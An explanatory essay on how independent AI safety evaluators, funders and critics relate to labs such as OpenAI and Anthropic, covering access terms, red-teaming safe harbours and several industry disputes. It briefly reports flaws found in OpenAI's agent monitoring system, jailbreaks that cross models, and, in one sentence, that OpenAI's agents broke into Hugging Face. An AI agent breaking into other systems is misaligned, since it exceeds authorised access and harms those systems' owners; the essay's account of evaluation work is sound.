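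Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after that review. SecureBio therefore knows that the company it is reviewing will decide whether to move it to a higher level, though it is reasonable for Anthropic to see how a new partner works before trusting it with more.

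A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with its four assessors that fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the pledge.

### What the evaluators agreed to

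The six METR researchers at Anthropic can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will have access to selected alignment tests, records of past training runs and a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests, because a long list of refusals would look bad.

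Interviews with staff are often the best way to learn what a company has overlooked, because its documents record what it chose to write down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six Apollo staff at OpenAI. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to others, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships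 over time.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo would have to find a record of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it, and asking might reveal who had talked. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to a statement from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it does little to help an employee who wants to warn someone discreetly.

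OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can't ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups may say publicly how the removals affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood had accepted much weaker terms that summer, when each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the two groups had no right to disclose redactions independently. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed the flaws they found that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

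Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Openness about redactions cannot make up for this restriction. If Apollo's Hobbhahn is right that release is no longer the important barrier to harm, the published results will leave out the models that matter most. Apollo's own project does cover internal use, and Apollo intends to publish its conclusions.

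*Work for rivals.* METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither lab has insisted that METR work for it alone. Individual researchers may face tighter rules, since the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "cool off periods". A short gap between jobs is sensible for someone who has just spent months reading a lab's training data. A rule covering whole organisations would do more damage because few groups can do this work. It would also prevent comparisons such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied internal models. Each company still approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose in that report.

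*Money and selection.* OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, but it will cover computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the lab they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, doesn't seem to fully meet that standard, because the consulting firm also has a large business helping companies adopt Claude. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be the lab's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He adds that, according to The Information, Goodfire had turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which at least suggests that Goodfire isn't for sale.

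### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's two November reports on Anthropic came from a separate project that began before the embedding, but its terms already gave METR the right to disclose redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

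Because METR had the right to disclose redactions, readers know that its estimate of a roughly doubled pace rests largely on evidence they can't examine. Otherwise, they might have assumed that the published evidence was all of it. They still can't tell whether METR interpreted the unpublished evidence correctly, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a line quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown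 calls, research group says*. Anthropic's share sale was approaching, which made this an awkward time for an evaluator to contradict it. This is fairly good evidence that access had not silenced METR, although METR is the best-known evaluator and can offend a lab at less risk than a newcomer could.

### Researchers who have no contract

Most academics who test AI models have no agreement with a lab beyond its standard customer terms. Those terms usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers must make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work. The lab can close the account of a researcher who does this and may be able to sue.

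In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues asked labs for two commitments. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The technical safe harbour protects them from losing their accounts. Since a lab can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal from prompts alone, the paper suggests universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or labs could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

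The technical commitment may matter more in practice, because lawsuits against academics are rare, whereas a lab can suddenly ban a researcher's account in the middle of a study. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a law against bypassing digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from platforms' terms and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't change.

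*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, dealt with what happens after someone finds a flaw. The usual routines for reporting security holes don't cover every flaw. Dangerous medical advice or leaked training data may not count as a security hole, and a researcher may not know whom to tell. The group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at the labs that cover much more than security and include legal protection, and a shared centre to pass reports on to everyone affected. The centre would help because the same prompt often gets past the safeguards on several companies' models, so if a researcher tells only OpenAI, Google's model may stay vulnerable for months.

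The labs have adopted parts of these proposals. Several already protected conventional security research in 2024, and OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the first paper. Anthropic began paying invited researchers to find jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. Google launched a dedicated reward scheme for AI bugs in October 2025, but it excluded jailbreaks and told people to report them through its products' feedback tools. None of the largest labs appears to have adopted all of the proposals, including independent vetting of researchers. An academic who wants protection still has to check whether each company's policy covers the planned experiment.

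### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The Transluce and Apollo agreements at least let readers know who provided the access. In January 2025 Epoch AI was criticized for not having told people who was paying for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI that it had released in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

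A LessWrong user pointed this out in January and said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have access that others lacked, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see nearly all of the solutions.

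Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had done its own test.

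Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 50 problems to make such a test possible. A model that had learned the other solutions would do much worse on these. But 50 problems are enough to detect only a large difference. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will typically be off by about 6 percentage points (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50), so a score of 15% wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated.

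The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one in December, probably used less computing power and faced an updated set of problems. The dispute damaged trust mainly because Epoch AI had agreed to keep quiet about OpenAI's role. If Epoch AI had disclosed that role from the start, contributors could have taken it into account when deciding whether to help, and readers could have treated the December score with caution.

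### Funders' ties to Anthropic

Several of the main donors to AI safety have personal or financial ties to the companies that their grantees study. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advising it and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple later married. She is now Anthropic's president, and he left the foundation and joined Anthropic in 2025.

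Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. He has since moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit, so he will not get richer if Anthropic does well, though the nonprofit may still have more to give away. A group unhappy with Coefficient Giving can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but most of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so safety groups may soon be applying for grants from the people whose company they criticise.

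Labs also fund outside research directly. In late 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman AI, and the Frontier Model Forum set up a fund of about the same size with several philanthropists. OpenAI and Anthropic have both contributed to the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. Having a public body choose the projects makes it harder for a lab to favor researchers it likes, but a lab that dislikes the results can still stop contributing.

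### When funders share their judgments

Funders talk to one another about applicants, partly to avoid paying twice for the same thing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a formal procedure for this. Several recommenders study the applications, and each states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. A program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend small amounts on whatever each values most. Donors can decide how much of their money to entrust to each recommender. One enthusiastic recommender can get an unusual project funded even if the others are unimpressed.

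Having several funders no longer protects unpopular projects when they all rely on the same assessment. Suppose three funders judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of approving a good but unpopular project. The chance that at least one approves it is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). If two of them follow the third, it falls to 60%. But independent judgment also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is about 27%. This is why *The Unilateralist's Curse* recommends some deference to the group when an action could do serious damage. A grant to write a critical report usually carries little danger, so the case for independent judgment is stronger.

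Some funders have recognised the problem. Until 2023, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker for AI safety, also worked at Open Philanthropy. The fund announced she would step down, partly to separate the two organisations' decisions. Open Philanthropy also offered to give the fund two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit.

### Do these ties silence critics?

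Funders may discourage criticism without threatening anyone, because a researcher who may need Coefficient Giving's money next year has a reason not to attack the foundation or a company close to it. In 2023, a group of researchers published long critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum under a shared pseudonym, Omega. The pseudonym suggests that they didn't feel entirely safe criticizing openly, although they may have worried about offending colleagues rather than funders.

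In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away most of their money, stopped paying for several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had supported. One of the groups that lost support was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and is headed by Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of Anthropic. Moskovitz cited risks to his reputation and limits on his attention, and the cuts also affected groups that had no quarrel with Anthropic, so they are poor evidence that Lightcone was punished for criticising the company. But they do show how vulnerable a group is when one donor supplies much of its budget. Lightcone has kept criticising Anthropic, with money from Tallinn's fund and many smaller donors.

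Defenders of the funders can point to grants that went to critics. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 while publishing strong reservations about its research, and it gave much larger sums over the next four years. The fund backed mainly by Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, has continued to support the institute since the institute began calling for a halt to the labs' most advanced work. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $9 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023. The center's political arm then co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic wanted weakened before it would offer even qualified support. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, published the article on the field's insularity that described the foundation's dominance.

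In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI, and several winners argued that the danger was much smaller or further off than the foundation believed. This shows that it tolerates disagreement about forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the foundation tolerates criticism of its friends, such as people at Anthropic, because an essay arguing that AI will arrive late doesn't embarrass them.

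These examples disprove the claim that funders with ties to Anthropic support only its admirers, but they can't show how many applicants avoided a subject because they expected a refusal. Funders could learn more by paying an outsider to survey applicants anonymously, including rejected ones, about what they had decided not to study or say.

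## Disputes that harmed safety work and disputes that improved it

People who disagree about hostility in AI safety often cite open disputes, which leave emails, court papers and resignation letters, whereas nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to propose. Some say that quarrels drove safety researchers out of their jobs or split their field, and others say that public pressure made companies behave better. Judging these claims requires asking what safety work stopped, started or changed, who says the dispute caused it, and what would probably have happened anyway.

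It is usually hardest to establish what would have happened without the dispute. Suppose five of a lab's twenty safety researchers resign in the six months after a public dispute. If five others had resigned in the six months before it, the dispute may have made no difference. If nobody had, the dispute looks more important, but the five may have left because the lab launched a successful product after the dispute and took computing power from the safety team to run it. They may disagree about why they left, and any who have joined a competitor have some reason to make their old employer look bad.

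### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In October 2023 Helen Toner and two colleagues published the paper *Decoding Intentions*. Toner was a strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The paper discusses costly signals, which are actions that reveal someone's intentions because a person who was bluffing would not accept the losses they bring. A company that holds back a finished product gives up money and attention, so outsiders have some reason to believe what it says about safety. According to The Decoder, the paper praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot Claude and criticised the hype that ChatGPT had generated.

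Altman reprimanded Toner, saying her paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism. He then tried to have her removed from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. A source told the New Yorker that he did so by setting directors against one another, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

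The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors wanted him back, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Toner and two other directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

A quarrel over a safety paper may have contributed to OpenAI's loss of its most cautious directors, but they also had complaints that were older than the paper. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter in November 2022, almost a year before the paper came out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that "outright lying" had made it impossible to trust Altman (Lawler, *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*).

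Senior employees had also complained about Altman. According to a press report listed by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, they described him as psychologically abusive, and their complaints were a major factor in the board's decision. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later testified that he had been considering it for at least a year. If that is right, the row over the paper may have affected the timing but was not the main cause.

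In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), Gwern argues that the paper was only a pretext. He says that expelling Toner over an inoffensive page that nobody had read would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board. Altman could then have appointed friendly directors and gained lasting control of the only body that oversaw him. This would explain why the other directors acted so suddenly, but Gwern inferred Altman's motive from the number of votes on each side.

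People also disagree about whether the dispute concerned safety at all. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review. Toner maintained that the dismissal was consistent with the board's duty to see that AI systems are built responsibly. These accounts are compatible, because a director who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells her is unable to oversee safety, even if she knows of no specific test that the company skipped.

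The board also found its formal power hard to use. Toner said a company lawyer tried to pressure her during the crisis, and *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she saw this as an intimidation tactic. She answered that the success of OpenAI's nonprofit mission did not by definition require the company's for-profit arm. Almost all the employees disagreed, and many were about to sell shares.

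The best-known losses to safety work came six months later, in May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of powerful AI had left.

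Sutskever probably would not have left when he did without the board crisis, since he had voted to dismiss a chief executive who then returned. The crisis explains Leike's departure less well, because he complained about priorities and resources. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers had also already left to found Anthropic about three years before the crisis. The crisis may have contributed to later departures by removing the directors worried employees could have appealed to, but few of those who left have said so. The success of ChatGPT would have put pressure on the safety teams regardless of who sat on the board.

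Some of the work continued after people resigned. Leike took up similar research at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, within two weeks. In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework that gave the board power to reverse decisions about releasing dangerous models. The company had announced the team responsible for the framework in October, before the crisis began, so the crisis may not have caused this improvement.

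### Researchers on present harms and researchers on extinction

The quarrel over which dangers of AI matter most involves two whole research fields, AI ethics and AI safety, while the fight over OpenAI's board involved only a small group of people. People in AI ethics study harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, and many of them think that talk of extinction takes attention and money from the people who suffer these harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The complaint from the safety side is that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call these the distraction argument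 and the scoping argument.

The distraction argument is a causal claim, and part of it can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

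Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment it made them think AI slightly more capable of causing those harms. Participants in the third experiment thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones and about equally serious if they happened.

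One result supported the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look true by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive and close to zero. A small effect is still possible, but there is no good evidence of one.

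The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. The participants were also members of a paid online panel. More importantly, someone can rate their worry about both biased hiring software and extinction at eight out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in its review of the evidence, arguing that the result counts against a simple claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes qualified her own claim in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

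Some critics make a less direct argument, that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, and that the resulting excitement draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract people from present harms.

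The experiments did not test whether the two groups of researchers can cooperate, because none of the participants had to work with anyone. To study actual collaboration, Roytburg and Miller started with more than 100,000 papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They sorted authors with at least two papers by field, using the keywords in their work, and examined who had written with whom. About 83% of the collaborations they counted were between people in the same field. If authors had chosen their partners without regard to field, the figure would have been close to half.

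Roytburg and Miller also argue that the remaining ties are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains that link the two fields. But when they kept the same network and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still about 53%, so most of the concentration seems to come from a few prolific people having very many co-authors. The separation itself looks real but moderate. In five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

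Two fields can collaborate rarely without being hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for hostility more directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They had a language model score 3,555 papers from the two fields on how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and then sorted the papers into four groups.

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
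|---|---|
| Does not seriously engage with it | 95.4% of the total |
| Mentions its concerns alongside its own but does not debate them | 72 |
| Works on a problem that both fields share | 59 |
| Tries to discredit it | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, though the counts were only about 26 and 6. Safety papers were somewhat more likely to work on shared problems. These counts depend on how a language model scored the papers, and the researchers' own scores at first agreed with the model's only moderately. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it may also have made the model look more reliable than it was.

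Journal and conference papers probably understate the hostility, since much of this quarrel has taken place in newspapers and on social media. Still, if the quarrel had strongly shaped research, there would probably be more than 32 hostile papers among thousands. The two fields also have different origins, methods and conferences. Researchers generally write papers with people who have similar training and work on similar questions, so safety and ethics researchers might collaborate about as rarely even if they had always been on good terms.

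The separation probably does some harm, whatever caused it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how benchmarks mislead, and how people get past a model's safeguards. If a filter blocks requests for help with weapons but also turns away harmless questions in a minority dialect, a safety researcher might measure only the first effect and an ethics researcher only the second. None of the 59 papers on shared problems dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. Roytburg and Miller suggest a common benchmark that would require a model both to resist attacks and to treat different groups fairly. But such proposals describe work that never began, and nobody has identified a joint project that the quarrel stopped.

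Confrontation may also have helped a little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that it can expose what a field takes for granted, including who counts as doing "real" safety work. They cite ethics researchers who argued in 2022 that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems often lack. That challenge was useful at the time, but it is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

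### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The quarrel between safety and ethics researchers was mostly verbal, but in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company, and it suggested that the nonprofits were somehow connected to him.

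*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) gives the fullest account of what OpenAI asked for. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI. The company asked the group to name all its funders, with dates and amounts, and demanded its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said that this included what former employees had told him and which congressional offices he had spoken to (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*).

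Encode, a three-person policy group, had worked on SB 53, a California law on AI transparency and whistleblowers. OpenAI asked it for all documents and communications about the bill or its potential effect on the company. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly received similar questions about SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the conversion, so Kwon thought it fair to ask who was behind the group. He said the other nonprofits also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, he added that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard, and that OpenAI had only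 submitted comments on SB 53, not opposed it.

Some of this is reasonable, because a company is entitled to find out whether the person suing it is also paying its critics, and Musk had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven groups. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk alone. Johnston said he would happily have answered that question, and The Midas Project's public tax filing showed it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. It is also hard to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53 to defend itself against him. In August a judge who had allowed some of OpenAI's inquiries said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain.

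The groups reported several kinds of harm. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that free legal help had saved his organisation thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A group without such help would have had to take that money from its research or campaigning. Johnston learned that he did not have to hand over everything, but insurers then refused to cover The Midas Project, and at least one said this was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Some people had talked to him about OpenAI in confidence. Even if he never gave up their names, a future source might decide that talking to a small nonprofit was too risky.

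Calvin also wrote, in a thread that Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces, that he kept quiet about his subpoena until the governor had signed SB 53 because he did not want to distract from the bill. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained to Field that people were discussing the subpoenas when they should have been discussing what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets.

However, OpenAI did not stop the groups' main work. SB 53 became law, and Bell kept criticising the company's structure after the conversion, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's nonprofit and its business were "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, but that depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and nothing suggests that the seven nonprofits would have changed the attorneys general's minds if OpenAI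 had left them alone. The Decoder reports that the groups denied any ties to Musk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had won its trial against him by May 2026, but the victory does not show whether OpenAI had needed the groups' records.

The loss of insurance is the best evidence of lasting damage because Johnston can point to a refusal and, in one case, the insurer's reason. But Landymore reports that press coverage of the dispute led brokers to turn Johnston away. Publicity may have protected the groups from quiet pressure while also making them look like bad risks to insurers.

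The subpoenas drew public criticism from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Relations between OpenAI and its critics were bad, but some employees clearly thought the critics should be able to work without fear of the company.

### Altman, Amodei and the Pentagon

Employees also crossed company lines in early 2026, when relations between Altman and Amodei were visibly poor. In February, Anthropic ran advertisements around the Super Bowl that mocked ads in chatbots, which OpenAI was about to introduce. Altman called Anthropic's advertisements dishonest. Two weeks later, at a summit in New Delhi, India's prime minister had a row of AI executives join hands for a photograph. Altman and Amodei stood next to each other but did not join hands.

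The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had higher stakes. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

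Altman had told his staff that OpenAI had the same two limits as Anthropic, and he asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the terms it had given OpenAI. But OpenAI had taken business that Anthropic had just lost for defending those limits. Altman later conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI strengthened the contract's wording on surveillance. Amodei attacked OpenAI's account of the deal in a message to his employees, then apologised for the message's tone after it leaked.

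Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to join Anthropic in refusing the same demands. After Anthropic went to court, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported it in a legal brief. They acted in a personal capacity and were a small minority of staff, so they could not commit either company to anything. Still, their public support for a direct competitor is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff simply adopt their leaders' hostilities.

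Nobody seems to have identified a joint safety project that stopped because of the quarrel. Pressure from Hegseth probably didn't cause Anthropic to drop its promise to pause development, though it did so in the same week as the Pentagon's deadline. The new policy tied pausing to Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which suggests that competition was the reason, and a company would struggle to rewrite its main safety policy in a few days.

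By September OpenAI was working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One explanation is that the summer's security incidents gave all the labs an urgent reason to cooperate. But that cannot be the only reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing another round of joint testing, and in 2025 a dispute over access to Claude had not stopped them from publishing the first. Labs can evidently work together even when their leaders dislike each other. The dislike may still have delayed the work or narrowed its scope, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether the talks would have gone faster if the leaders had been on better terms.

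The change in OpenAI's contract is the most concrete result of the dispute. Altman was under pressure from customers, the press and his own employees, so their letter deserves only part of the credit. The public cannot see how the Pentagon applies the new wording.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Public pressure had a much clearer effect in May 2024. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused when he left that spring, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

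An agreement of this kind directly affects safety work because former employees are among the few people who know how a lab tests its models and no longer work under its authority. If they have promised never to criticise the lab, outsiders cannot tell whether the promise is the reason they haven't complained. Some critics of extinction warnings suspect that labs welcome such warnings as a distraction from other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues against this on the grounds that OpenAI's agreements suggest the company was trying to restrict discussion of every kind of harm.

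The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and had his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them.

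Altman gave a rival explanation, saying that OpenAI had already been revising its exit papers for about a month. That may be true, but a new form for future departures would not have freed the people who had signed the old one. Some of them had waited years, and OpenAI released them within days of the exposure. Piper's reporting, and the former employees who gave her the documents, very likely caused or greatly hastened at least their release.

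Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong at the end of June that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements and had required people to keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied within days that some of the company's standard severance agreements had included such terms, and that this conflicted with its mission. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

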